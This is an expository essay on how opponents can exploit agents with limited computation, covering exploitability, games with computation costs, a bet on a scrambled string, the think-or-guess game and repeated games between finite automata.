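# Exploiting agents with limited computation, and what it costs to build the situations that fool them

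## How limited computation lets an opponent profit

Bounded rationality is the study of decisions by agents that cannot work out everything relevant to a choice before they must make it. Herbert Simon coined the term, and most researchers who use it ask what such agents do or should do. A narrower question is whether an opponent who notices the limit can profit by building a situation slightly too hard for the agent. The answer depends on how much the situation costs to build, how often the opponent can use it, and how much the agent loses each time.

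In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, Fortnow and Santhanam (2009) study a game in which the opponent names a whole number and the agent wins if it finds the number's prime factors. In standard game theory, which ignores computation time, the agent always wins because a long enough search will factor any number. In practice the opponent would probably win, because it can quickly multiply two large primes and name the product.

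A decision procedure is the algorithm an agent uses to turn what it knows into a choice. A bounded agent has a decision procedure that must stop within a limited amount of time, memory or money, and its computation budget is the most computation it can use on one choice. The opponent's construction cost is whatever it spends to find or build a situation that the agent handles badly, including any payoff it gives up or risks in doing so.

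Exploitability measures how much a strategy can lose to an opponent who knows it. Take a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and let V be its value, the most that the agent can guarantee itself on average. If u(s, t) is the agent's expected payoff when it plays s and the opponent plays t, then

exploitability(s) = V − min u(s, t),

where the minimum runs over every strategy t open to the opponent. The t that reaches the minimum is the opponent's best response. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it this way for games of many moves, and *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) has the same definition for games that fit in a table of payoffs. In matching pennies, where each player shows one side of a coin and the opponent wins a dollar if the sides match and loses one if they differ, V is zero. An agent that shows heads 70%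 of the time loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 dollars a round to an opponent who always shows heads, so its exploitability is 0.4.

The formula leaves out the computation an opponent needs to find its best response, which is the main obstacle in large games. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, has about 10^160 decision points, far too many for anyone to compute an exact best response. Timbers and colleagues also point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They propose training a second program to beat the first and measuring how much training it needs. That amount is close to the effort of building a situation that fools the first program, and it distinguishes the two chess programs.

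### Capping computation and charging for it

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes two ways to model agents with limited computation. Neyman (1985) restricted players to finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states, and using more computation within that limit doesn't lower their payoffs. Rubinstein (1986) let players choose larger automata, but made their payoffs depend on the number of states as well as on the moves. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) extends Rubinstein's approach to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and lets payoffs depend on running time, memory or program size.

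The same agent may do best with different choices depending on whether it has a fixed time limit or loses reward for each second it computes. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Russell and Subramanian, describes a decision procedure only by its run time and its quality, which is the average reward its recommendation brings. In one example, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the agent should run the second, because it is the best one that finishes in time. If the agent instead loses 0.05 of reward per second, it should run the third, which nets 0.35 against 0.25 for the second. If it loses more than 0.1 per second, all three procedures leave it with a net loss, and it should skip the calculation. An opponent must therefore build a problem that exceeds the time limit to exploit the first kind of agent, but against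 the second kind, the problem need only take long enough that the lost reward exceeds the value of the answer.

Halpern and Pass illustrate the second case with a guessing game. The agent receives a random odd number, n bits long, and can either say whether it is prime or play safe and take $1. A right answer earns $2, and a wrong one loses $1,000. If computation is free, the agent should work out the answer for every n. If working it out costs c dollars, the agent nets 2 − c, which beats playing safe only when c is below 1. An agent that guesses, and is right with probability p, expects 2p − 1,000(1 − p), which exceeds $1 only when p is above 1,001/1,002, or roughly 99.9%. For large numbers, then, playing safe can be the best choice, even though an agent with unlimited computation would earn twice as much.

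Fast primality tests exist, so the game suits a person without a computer, as Halpern and colleagues assume for their version. The number is also random, and about one in every 0.35n odd n-bit numbers is prime. Above about 2,900 bits, an agent could therefore answer "composite" without looking at the number and earn more on average than the safe dollar. This would fail if an opponent picked the number, because the opponent would pick a prime.

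Capping computation also causes problems. Fortnow and Santhanam object that under a limit of 100 seconds, an agent that needs 101 gets nothing, which is unlike any real situation. In their own model, the payoff shrinks gradually with computing time. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) raises a less obvious problem with players limited to polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This is the usual formal stand-in for feasible computation. In the paper's guessing game, such a player's best response still includes trying to break the encryption by brute force, because the attempt doesn't reduce the payoff and might work. A cap alone therefore leaves agents using all their allowed time to search for secrets they have practically no chance of finding.

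### A bet on a scrambled string

In a simple example, an opponent picks a secret string of k bits at random and scrambles it with a one-to-one function that is easy to compute and hard to invert. It shows the agent the result and offers a $1 bet, at even odds, on some yes-or-no property of the secret. The opponent knows the secret, so it takes the winning side. The agent can scramble candidate strings and look for a match, but it only has enough computation to try 2^40 of them, about a trillion. If it finds the secret, it sees that it would lose and declines. Otherwise, it gives each side a 50% chance of winning and accepts.

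There are 2^k possible secrets, so for k of 40 or more the search succeeds with probability 2^40/2^k = 2^(40−k). Otherwise the agent loses its dollar, so its expected loss is 1 − 2^(40−k) dollars.

| Length of secret (k) | Chance that the agent finds it | Expected loss per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | $0 |
| 41 | 50% | $0.50 |
| 43 | 12.5% | $0.875 |
| 50 | about 0.1% | about $0.999 |

Three bits beyond the budget give the opponent seven-eighths of the most it could ever win, and the next seven add only 12 cents. Suppose that scrambling k bits takes about k² steps. Going from 40 bits to 50 then raises the opponent's work from 1,600 steps to 2,500, while a full search must cover 1,024 times as many candidates. The opponent doesn't need to know the budget exactly, because overshooting it by ten bits adds very little work.

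The table assumes that the agent tries candidates in an order unrelated to the property. The agent could do better when the secret is only slightly too long for it to test every candidate. If half of all 41-bit strings have the property, an agent that can list just those 2^40 strings could test them all, and a failed search would prove that the secret lacks the property. With a few more bits, the agent would learn almost nothing from a failed search.

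All of this depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that any exist, and a proof would also establish P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) adds that one-to-one one-way functions require a still stronger assumption, though cryptographers routinely rely on such assumptions. The bet needs the one-to-one condition because otherwise two strings, one with the property and one without, could produce the same scrambled output.

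The opponent must also choose the property with care, because a function can hide a string as a whole and still leak parts of it. *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, where one yes-or-no fact about the secret (its Jacobi symbol) is easy to compute from the encrypted version. The opponent wants a hard-core bit, which Levin (2003), in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*, describes as a property for which guessing with any noticeable advantage is as hard as recovering the entire string. Cryptographers know how to get one from any one-way function. These guarantees concern long strings. For a particular function at 43 bits, the table only assumes that trying candidates is the best attack.

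Levin also points out that the scheme could fail even if some strings were hard to recover, because hard instances might take as long to find as to solve. The time needed to construct one would then grow as fast as the agent's search time, making it impractical for any opponent. Fortnow and Santhanam find the same condition in the factoring game. Under a natural assumption about the relative amounts by which computation reduces the two players' payoffs, the opponent has a winning equilibrium exactly when it can quickly generate numbers that are hard to factor on average. In that equilibrium, it sends a random hard number and the agent gives up at once. They report similar results for any one-way function. Computation reduces both players' payoffs in their game, as it does in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*, which makes the equilibrium harder to analyse than the bet here.

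### Why difficulty alone does no harm

Suppose instead that a coin flip decides who gets which side of the bet, and everything else stays the same. When the agent's search fails, it wins half the time, so its expected loss is zero at both 41 bits and 5,000. An agent that finds the secret could even profit by accepting only when the coin puts it on the winning side, which at 41 bits is worth 25 cents a bet. In the original version, the agent loses money because the opponent chooses its side after seeing the answer.

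The agent also has to accept. Refusing every such bet takes no computation and loses nothing. Since refusal guarantees zero, and an opponent who always takes the winning side can hold the agent to zero, V is zero too, and the policy of refusing has an exploitability of zero. The policy of searching and then accepting has an exploitability of 1 − 2^(40−k). Its flaw is to treat fifty-fifty, a reasonable estimate for the property, as the chance of winning the bet. An informed opponent offers only the losing side, so the offer is itself evidence, and the agent can draw that inference without inverting anything. (Dutch books, sets of bets that lose money whatever the answer, turn on inconsistencies in the agent's own odds.)

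Whether the agent has acted well therefore depends on the rule it followed across all such offers. Judging single choices gives strange results. Halpern and colleagues observe that in the primality game, if one picks the best algorithm after fixing the number, the winner is always a trivial program that prints "prime" or "not prime" and halts. That program is perfect for that number, but the agent can't use this result because it doesn't know which of the two programs to run. An online essay, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, gives a similar example with a scrambled string of 512 bits. The secret behind it contains ten e's when written in hexadecimal, so "ten" is the best guess for that string. Yet a sensible policy would guess the average for strings of that length, which is 8 (the essay mistakenly says 32), because no feasible program could store the right answer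 for more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings.

Russell and Subramanian turn this into a standard, which they call bounded optimality. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E),

where the maximum is over all programs l that M can run, and V(l, M, E) here means the program's expected utility, averaged over the environments by their probability. Nobody can write a program that always finds the best chess move on an ordinary computer within tournament time. Among the programs that fit in the computer's memory, though, at least one has the highest expected score, and that is the one to want.

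A program can meet this standard and still lose to an opponent. Suppose honest bets earn the agent 5 cents each on average, rigged ones with 50-bit secrets cost it a dollar, and it lacks the computation to tell them apart. Accepting every bet beats refusing every bet as long as fewer than about one in 21 is rigged. Then the agent's best available policy may be one that an opponent can exploit.

### What the opponent earns

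The opponent's profit is N × L − C, where N is the number of times it uses the situation, L is the agent's loss per use and C is the construction cost. If the scrambling program costs $5 to write and each further secret costs almost nothing, an opponent profits after six bets with 43-bit secrets, or eleven with 41-bit secrets.

An opponent often cannot reuse a trick. *Bi-Level Game-Theoretic Planning of Cyber Deception for Cognitive Arbitrage* (2025) models a defender who sets decoys for computer intruders. An intruder who recognises a decoy does not fall for it again, so the defender can use each technique only once, and a single success has to cover the cost of installing it. The scrambled string can be used for longer, because the opponent can draw a new secret for every bet. But an agent that keeps records will grow suspicious, since the chance of losing ten fair bets in a row is 1 in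 1,024. If the agent stops betting after ten losses, the opponent has made $10 minus C.

An opponent can make more money by deliberately losing some bets. If it wins only 60% of them, L drops from almost a dollar to 20 cents, but the agent needs roughly 240 bets to gather evidence as strong as those ten straight losses gave it. By then the opponent has collected about $48.

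## When both thinking and complicating the problem have a price

An agent that keeps losing may start to think harder, and an opponent facing a more careful agent may stop complicating the agent's problems. Because each side's best choice depends on the other's, calculating the opponent's profit requires a model in which both sides choose strategies and bear the costs. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai build such a model in *An Approach to Bounded Rationality*. They take an ordinary game and subtract from each player's payoff the cost of that player's chosen strategy. The cost can be money, time, or a measure of size such as the number of states in a finite automaton.

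One of their examples is a computer chess match with a $100,000 prize. Each player can buy program A for $10,000 or the stronger program B for $50,000. White's chances of winning, excluding draws, are as follows.

| | Black uses A | Black uses B |
|---|---|---|
| White uses A | 55% | 13% |
| White uses B | 93% | 51% |

Program B raises White's chance of winning by 38 percentage points over program A, whichever program Black buys. That gain is worth $38,000, but B costs $40,000 more than A, so White buys A. Black gains 42 points from the same upgrade, worth $42,000, and so buys B. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by switching alone. Black wins 87% of the time and nets $37,000 to White's $3,000, even though White has the advantage on the board and both face the same prices. If the programs were free, both players would use B and White would win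 51% of the time.

### Making each side pay the other

A zero-sum game is no longer zero-sum when strategies have costs. Suppose the agent plays strategy i at a cost of a(i), the opponent plays j at a cost of b(j), and the opponent pays the agent M(i,j), which may be negative. The agent nets M(i,j) − a(i) and the opponent nets −M(i,j) − b(j). The sum is −a(i) − b(j), which depends on their strategies, so the usual theory of zero-sum games, including the value V in the definition of exploitability, no longer applies directly.

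The way round this is to imagine that each player pays its cost to the other player. The agent then nets

M(i,j) − a(i) + b(j)

and the opponent nets exactly the negative of that, so the new game is zero-sum. If the agent switches from i to some other strategy i′, its payoff changes by

[M(i′,j) − a(i′)] − [M(i,j) − a(i)]

in both games. The b(j) term cancels because the agent's choice has no effect on it, and a(i) cancels in the same way when the opponent switches. Each player therefore has the same best responses in the two games, which means that the games also have the same equilibria. This covers equilibria in which the players choose at random, since the cancellation holds for averages too. Moulin and Vial had defined this kind of strategic equivalence in 1978.

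Let V now be the value of the zero-sum version. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai use it to extend the min-max theorem, which says that each player in a zero-sum game has a strategy guaranteeing it the value of the game. In the game with costs, the agent has a strategy that nets at least V − b on average, where b is the average cost of whatever strategy the opponent uses. The opponent has a strategy that nets at least −V − a, where a is the average cost of the agent's strategy. Each player's guarantee depends on the other's costs, even though each bears only its own, because the guarantees come from the zero-sum version. There, the agent's strategy guarantees it V, but that includes receiving b, so without that payment it is sure of only V − b. The two guarantees add up to −a − b, the players' total average payoff, so neither player can be sure of more.

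In equilibrium, a player may have several strategies that are equally good for itself but very different for the other player. In another of their examples, each player has four strategies, which subtract 1, 2, 3 and 4 from its payoff. If the second player uses its fourth strategy instead of its third, the first player's net payoff falls from 2 to 1, while the second player's stays the same.

In *Equilibria of the Colonel Blotto Games with Costs*, Kaźmierowski (2024) finds the same thing in a contest where two commanders divide troops among battlefields and the larger force wins each one. He uses the cost-swapping step to compute equilibria in polynomial time. His small example has two battlefields, and each side can hire up to two units at a cost of 1 each. In one equilibrium, both sides hire nobody and net zero. In another, both send one unit to each battlefield, so every battle is a tie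 and each side loses 2.

All of this requires each player's cost to depend only on its own strategy. If the chess players rented computers by the hour, White's bill would depend on how long Black's program kept the game going, and the cancellation would fail.

### Think or guess

Suppose an opponent hands the agent a problem and can either leave it plain or pay c to complicate it. Without knowing which the opponent chose, the agent can guess for free or pay t to work out the right answer. A guess is good enough for a plain problem, but if the agent guesses on a complicated one, it loses L to the opponent. With L = $10, t = $2 and c = $1, the net payoffs are as follows, with the agent's first.

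| | Opponent leaves it plain | Opponent complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guesses | $0, $0 | −$10, $9 |
| Agent thinks | −$2, $0 | −$2, −$1 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the agent always guesses, the opponent should complicate every problem. But then the agent should think, which makes complicating a waste of money. Once the opponent stops complicating problems, the agent should go back to guessing. So in the only equilibrium, both choose at random.

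If the opponent complicates the problem with probability p, the agent loses pL on average by guessing and t by thinking. The agent is willing to mix guessing and thinking only when these losses are equal, so p = t/L, or 0.2. If the agent guesses with probability q, the opponent earns qL − c on average by complicating the problem and nothing by leaving it plain. The opponent is willing to mix only when qL = c, so q = c/L, or 0.1.

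The agent's expected loss is then t, or $2 per problem, and the opponent's expected profit is zero. The agent spends an average of $1.80 per problem on thinking, since it thinks 90% of the time. It loses the other 20 cents by guessing on complicated problems, which happens once in 50 rounds and costs $10 each time. The opponent collects those 20 cents but spends the same amount complicating one problem in five, at $1 each.

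In the zero-sum version of this game, V is −$1.80. The min-max result therefore guarantees the agent −$1.80 minus whatever the opponent spends, which comes to −$2 in equilibrium. This guarantee weakens as the opponent spends more. If the opponent complicated every problem, the agent's equilibrium mixture would lose $2.80 a round, while thinking every time would never lose more than $2. An agent unsure whether its opponent is playing the equilibrium therefore has good reason to think every time.

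How often the agent thinks depends on the opponent's costs, and how often the opponent complicates problems depends on the agent's. Suppose c rises from $1 to $5. The opponent still complicates one problem in five, because that rate keeps the agent willing to mix thinking and guessing. The agent now guesses half the time, so on average it spends $1 on thinking and loses $1 to complicated problems. Its total loss is still $2, so making complication more expensive for the opponent doesn't help the agent here. Cutting t to $1 does halve the agent's loss. The agent thinks as often as before, but the opponent complicates half as many problems.

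The game has the same structure as the inspection game, in which a citizen decides whether to commit a crime and an inspector decides whether to carry out a costly inspection. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a version in which the equilibrium crime rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal. The equilibrium inspection rate is the citizen's gain from crime divided by the penalty. A harsher penalty therefore reduces inspections but does not change the crime rate.

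That solution assumes perfectly rational players who randomise on purpose, which is awkward for an agent with limited computation. But players who learn from experience can reach the same odds. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by sticking to its best single action throughout. Ben-Sasson, Kalai and Kalai show that if both players use methods whose average regret shrinks to zero, the long-run frequencies of their choices approach equilibrium, just as in a zero-sum game without costs. Some of these methods require a player to observe only its own payoffs, so the agent wouldn't need to know c. However, only the long-run frequencies settle, so the opponent could still complicate every problem for long spells.

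### When the odds break down

The equilibrium above requires both c and t to be below L. If c is above L, the opponent loses money by complicating a problem, even against an agent that always guesses. So the opponent leaves every problem plain, the agent guesses every time, and neither loses anything. When c drops just below L, the agent's expected loss jumps from zero to $2, but the opponent still earns nothing.

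If t is above L, thinking costs more than the mistake it prevents, so the agent always guesses and the opponent always complicates the problem. With L = $10 and c = $1, the opponent nets $9 a round. The same happens when an agent's fixed computation budget is too small for the complicated problem. If t is below L, the agent thinks carefully often enough to eliminate the opponent's profit. The opponent therefore gains much more from pushing t above L than from lowering c.

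An agent that can refuse the problem has a third option. If refusing costs it f, because it gives up some honest business, refusing has the same effect as thinking at a cost of f. The agent loses the smaller of t and f, if that is less than L. In the bet on the scrambled string, f was zero, so the agent could avoid any loss by refusing.

The example also assumes that thinking costs $2 whether or not the problem is complicated. More realistically, plain problems would take less thought, so suppose thinking costs 50 cents on a plain problem and $2 on a complicated one. The agent's cost now depends on the opponent's choice, so the cost-swapping argument fails, but a game this small can still be solved directly. The opponent complicates with probability 0.5/(10 + 0.5 − 2), or about 6%, and the agent loses about 59 cents a round. If the opponent can raise the cost of thinking on complicated problems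 to $9, it complicates a third of them and the agent loses $3.33 a round. At $10 or more, the agent stops thinking. As in the scrambled string example, raising the agent's cost of thinking can cost the opponent very little.

Thinking may also fail. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes this possibility in the inspection game by letting an inspection catch a violator only with some probability. In the think-or-guess game, suppose thinking solves a complicated problem with probability s and otherwise does no better than a guess. An agent that thinks about a complicated problem then loses t + (1 − s)L on average. If each player's two options again have equal expected payoffs, the opponent complicates with probability t/(sL), the agent guesses with probability (c/L − 1 + s)/s, and the agent's expected loss is t/s. These results hold only when c is above (1 − s)L and t is below sL.

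| Chance that thinking works | Opponent complicates | Agent guesses | Agent's expected loss | Opponent's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | $2.00 | $0 |
| 95% | 21% | 5% | $2.11 | $0 |
| 80% | always | never | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| 50% | always | never | $7.00 | $4.00 |
| 10% | always | always | $10.00 | $9.00 |

When s is above 90%, the agent can make complication unprofitable by thinking often enough. Below 90%, the agent's failures alone earn the opponent more than the $1 that complication costs, so the opponent complicates every problem even if the agent never guesses. The agent's loss jumps from about $2.22 to $3 as s falls below 90%. A cheap way of complicating problems therefore matters a lot when the agent's thinking is unreliable, although it made no difference when its thinking always worked.

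### Ortega and Lee's imaginary adversary

In the think-or-guess game the agent buys all of the thinking or none of it. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, start from a model in which thinking comes by degrees. The agent has default odds p₀(x) of picking each option x, which are the odds it would use without deliberating. Deliberation moves it to new odds p(x), and a larger move costs more. The agent acts as if it were choosing p to maximise

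Σ p(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)],

where U(x) is the payoff of option x and log is the natural logarithm. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of odds is from another, and β sets its price in units of payoff. The best odds are proportional to p₀(x)e^(βU(x)). When β is large, deviation is cheap and the agent nearly always picks the best option. When β is close to zero, it stays near its default odds.

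In Ortega and Lee's account, the agent tries to maximise its ordinary payoff and runs out of resources partway. To an outside observer, the result looks as if the agent had been optimising the formula, but Ortega and Lee don't assume that it works any of this out.

They then show that the cost of deviating can be rewritten as the work of an adversary. Hold p fixed and choose numbers C(x) to make

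−Σ p(x)C(x) + Σ p₀(x)e^(βC(x))

as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to each C(x) to zero gives p(x) = βp₀(x)e^(βC(x)), so

C(x) = (1/β) log[p(x)/(βp₀(x))].

Putting this back into the expression turns it into −(1/β) Σ p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)], which is the deviation cost from the agent's objective, plus a constant that doesn't depend on p. The constant has no effect on which p is best. The agent's choice is therefore the one that solves

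max over p, min over C, of Σ p(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x)e^(βC(x)).

The agent chooses how likely it is to pick each option, and an imaginary adversary then subtracts C(x) from each option's payoff. The last sum is the adversary's penalty. It grows exponentially with the size of each subtraction and is larger for options the agent would pick often by default. The penalty has a plus sign because the adversary's loss counts as the agent's gain, as the opponent's cost b(j) did in the zero-sum version of a game with costs.

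Suppose two options have payoffs of 1 and 0, the default odds are equal, and β = 1. The agent picks the better option with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. The adversary subtracts log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 from the better option, leaving 0.62. For the worse option, the same formula gives log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, so the adversary adds 0.62, and both options are now worth the same. Ortega and Lee prove that the adversary always equalises the options in this way, which matches the condition that made both players willing to mix in the think-or-guess game.

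Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which distortions the agent's odds protect it from. They are the ones that satisfy

Σ p₀(x)e^(βC(x)) ≤ 1.

In the example, no distortion within this limit can push the agent's average payoff below 0.62. An agent that always took the better option could get as little as 0.31, and one that flipped a coin could be sure of only 0.50. Randomising therefore protects the agent, but the limit also restricts the adversary severely. The adversary can lower one option's payoff only by raising another's, and it can never lower the better option's payoff by more than 0.69.

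Brekelmans and colleagues also divide the adversary's penalty by β. This makes no difference when β = 1 and never changes the agent's odds, but it otherwise changes what the options end up worth. With β = 2, Ortega and Lee's penalty would leave both options worth 1.06, more than the better one was worth before the adversary changed it. The rescaled penalty leaves them worth 0.72.

Real opponents face no such limit. One who could subtract 1 from the better option without changing the other would reduce the agent's payoff to zero. A real opponent's construction cost also doesn't have to rise exponentially, and with the scrambled string it rose much more slowly. A real opponent can also make the problem harder without changing the payoffs, and the formula has no term for that.

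An agent's random choices also don't show that it is guarding against someone. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that the same probabilities fit many different adversaries, depending on β and on how one measures deviation. Ortega and Lee themselves remark that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximises. Their result shows that two optimisation problems have the same solution, which is useful when one is easier to solve, but it doesn't estimate how much a real opponent could earn from the agent.

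### When cheaper thinking hurts

A lower penalty for thinking always helps the agent in the think-or-guess game, because its loss equals that penalty, t, as long as thinking is worthwhile. Seeman (2013) shows in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* that in some other games, a player can do worse in equilibrium after the penalty for its computation falls.

His simplest example gives two players the same large number. A player who factors it earns 1, and a player who leaves it to the other earns 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. Suppose the first player has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number and the second has a quantum computer that can factor it without penalty. The second player has to do the work, and the first earns 3. If the first player also gets a quantum computer, there are two new equilibria, and it earns only 1 in each. Its inability to factor had worked as a threat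 it could not take back. The old equilibrium still exists, though, so the upgrade hurts the first player only if play moves to one of the new ones.

The players in that game partly share an interest, since both want somebody to factor the number. Exploitation is usually closer to pure competition, where the effect is harder to produce. Seeman proves that the effect can't happen to a player if the payoffs before costs always add up to the same total and the other player's costs are the same for all its strategies. It can happen when both players' costs vary, as he shows with a game whose payoffs before costs always total 6. The payoffs are as follows, with the first player as the agent.

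| | Opponent plays C (free) | Opponent plays D (costs 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A (costs 1.5) | 6, 0 | 2, 4 |
| Agent plays B (free) | 4, 2 | 1, 5 |

After subtracting costs, the opponent prefers D if the agent plays A (0.5 against 0) and C if the agent plays B (2 against 1.5). In the only equilibrium, both players play each of their strategies half the time, and the agent nets 2.5. If A had no cost, the agent would earn more from A than from B whatever the opponent did, so it would always play A. The opponent would then always play D, and the agent's payoff would fall to 2. When A had a cost, the agent played B half the time, which gave the opponent a reason to play C, and the agent does better against C.

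The agent loses here because the opponent knows about the change. Seeman cites a similar result by Neyman, that learning something new can't hurt a player in equilibrium if the others don't know about it. If A secretly became free, the opponent would keep mixing evenly and the agent could earn 4 by always playing A, at least until the opponent noticed that the agent had stopped playing B.

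## Repeated games between machines of unequal size

An opponent can notice that an agent has stopped playing B only by watching it for many rounds, and what the opponent learns depends on how much it can remember. Game theorists study this by having finite automata play the same game repeatedly. An automaton starts in one of its internal states. Each state specifies a move, and a table gives the next state for every move the other player might make.

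In matching pennies, the opponent wins if the coins match. An agent that repeats heads, heads, tails needs three states, one for each step, and an agent that repeats a ten-step pattern needs ten. An opponent who knows the ten-step pattern can copy it with ten states of its own and win every round.

### Predicting an unknown pattern

Suppose the opponent knows only that the pattern has ten steps. It can remember the agent's last ten moves and show whichever side the agent showed ten rounds ago. After the first ten rounds it always wins, because the agent is repeating itself. There are 2^10 possible records of ten moves, so this opponent needs 1,024 states, or 2^n states for a pattern of n steps.

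A better design would save the opponent very few states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) gives the precise reason. While the opponent keeps winning, the agent's moves match the opponent's, so each of the opponent's states always leads to the same next state. The opponent must therefore eventually enter a loop of states whose moves reproduce the agent's pattern. There are 99 different ten-step patterns, excluding those that repeat a shorter pattern and counting each pattern once regardless of its starting step. Each needs its own loop of at least ten states, and no state can belong to two loops, so the opponent needs at least 990 states.

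An agent with ten states can also react to what the opponent does, for example by changing its pattern whenever it wins. There are about 10^24 ten-state automata for this game. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) describes an opponent that beats them all by guessing and checking. The opponent assumes that the agent is the first automaton on a list of them all and plays to beat it. If the opponent loses a round, the guess was wrong, and the opponent tries the next automaton. This opponent needs about 10^25 states.

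Makarov noticed that the opponent only has to guess how the agent behaves after losing a round, because once the guess is correct, the agent never wins again. That leaves fewer than 41,000 possibilities. After a wrong guess, the opponent no longer knows which state the agent is in, so it has to try each possibility many times. By Makarov's formulas, the opponent needs under a billion states, and for general n the number is 2^n times a polynomial in n.

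### How much larger the opponent must be

Ben-Porath's main theorem, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1993, covers every zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The agent chooses an automaton with n states and the opponent chooses one with Q(n) states, where Q(n) is at least n. Each can choose its automaton at random, but only before play begins. The payoff is the average per round over an endless game. Let V be the value of a single round.

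- If ln Q(n)/n tends to zero as n grows, the value of the repeated game tends to V. In the limit, the opponent gains nothing from its extra states.
- If Q(n) is at least n²·kⁿ·n^(hn), where k is the number of moves the agent has and h the number the opponent has, the agent can guarantee itself no more than if it had to reveal every move in advance. In matching pennies, it loses a dollar a round.

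The first condition allows the opponent n², n^100, or even e^√n states. The agent can keep an opponent of that size from exploiting it by choosing its pattern at random. Suppose an agent with 1,000 states flips a fair coin 1,000 times before the game and then repeats that sequence forever. If the opponent starts in any given state and plays through the sequence once, each of its guesses is right with probability one half, so its chance of winning 600 or more of the 1,000 rounds is below one in 400 million.

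On later passes through the sequence, the opponent may have learned something, but its state at the start of a pass must contain everything it has learned. If it has a million states, it can start in only a million ways, so the chance that at least one of them leads to 600 wins is still below one in 400. Starting states that win this often become exponentially rarer as n grows, so the opponent needs exponentially many states to have a good chance of including one.

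*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) narrows the wide gap between these two conditions. Neyman had already shown that in matching pennies, an opponent with 2.001ⁿ states can push the agent's average towards a loss of a dollar a round. Neyman and Spencer find that the agent does only slightly better than that against an opponent with 1.999ⁿ states. To be sure of predicting the agent almost perfectly in every zero-sum game, the opponent needs a number of states that grows at least roughly as fast as cⁿ, where c is the number of moves open to whichever player has fewer. Neyman and Spencer leave open how well an opponent with, say, 1.5ⁿ states can predict.

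The opponent also needs time to learn. Neyman and Spencer cite a result from *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) that an opponent with unlimited memory predicts an n-state agent almost perfectly in the limit if the number of rounds grows faster than n log n. Neyman has conjectured that such an opponent gains nothing in the limit if the number of rounds grows more slowly than n log n.

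An opponent can have exponentially many states without needing much memory, because a computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible configurations. It can record a 1,000-step pattern in 125 bytes, about as much storage as the agent needs to hold the pattern. The agent in these theorems also can't flip coins once play has begun. If it could, it would need only one state to show heads or tails with equal probability every round, and no opponent could exploit it, however large.

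### Holding a strategy and finding it

Ben-Porath counts the states an opponent needs to carry out a strategy, but not the work of choosing one. He suggests imagining players of unlimited ability who must leave the play to limited machines. For a real opponent, finding the strategy is part of the work of building the machine, and it can take much more or much less effort than the machine's size suggests.

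*Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) studies how quickly an opponent can learn to exploit an unfamiliar automaton with n states. For matching pennies, it gives a method that takes a number of rounds polynomial in n. The opponent repeatedly plays a fixed test sequence and uses the automaton's replies to guess which state it has reached. For each guess, the opponent builds a list of winning moves, one at a time. If a list that used to win loses, the opponent has confused two states, so it lengthens the test sequence to tell them apart. This can happen at most n(n − 1)/2 times. Once a list is long enough, it must contain a cycle, which the opponent can repeat forever.

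The same task can take exponentially long in the prisoner's dilemma. In Fortnow and Whang's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Their agent defects until the opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 21 states, the sequence can be 20 moves long. An opponent who knows the sequence can play it in 20 rounds and then collect 4 points a round, but one who doesn't may need about a million rounds to find it.

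During that search, the opponent has to cooperate in about half of the rounds, and it scores nothing in those rounds. By the end of a full search, it has about 524,000 fewer points than if it had always defected. Once it knows the sequence, it earns 3 extra points a round, so it makes up the loss after about 175,000 more rounds. If other agents run the same program, it can use the sequence on them without searching again.

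Matching pennies is easier because the agent has no way to reward or punish the opponent for exploring. The opponent can win up to a dollar each round, whichever side the agent shows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can get up to 4 points if the agent cooperates but at most 1 if it doesn't. Some agents would even punish one early move forever, so Fortnow and Whang give the opponent a grace period and compare its later results only with those of strategies that began the same way.

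In matching pennies, an opponent with a computable strategy can eventually win every round against any agent that runs a polynomial-time program. The opponent lists all such programs, assumes that the agent is running the first, and moves to the next whenever it loses. This can take a very long time. If the agent generates its moves from a secret 128-bit key, the opponent may have to work through something like 2^128 wrong guesses, although an opponent who had the key could easily copy the agent's moves.

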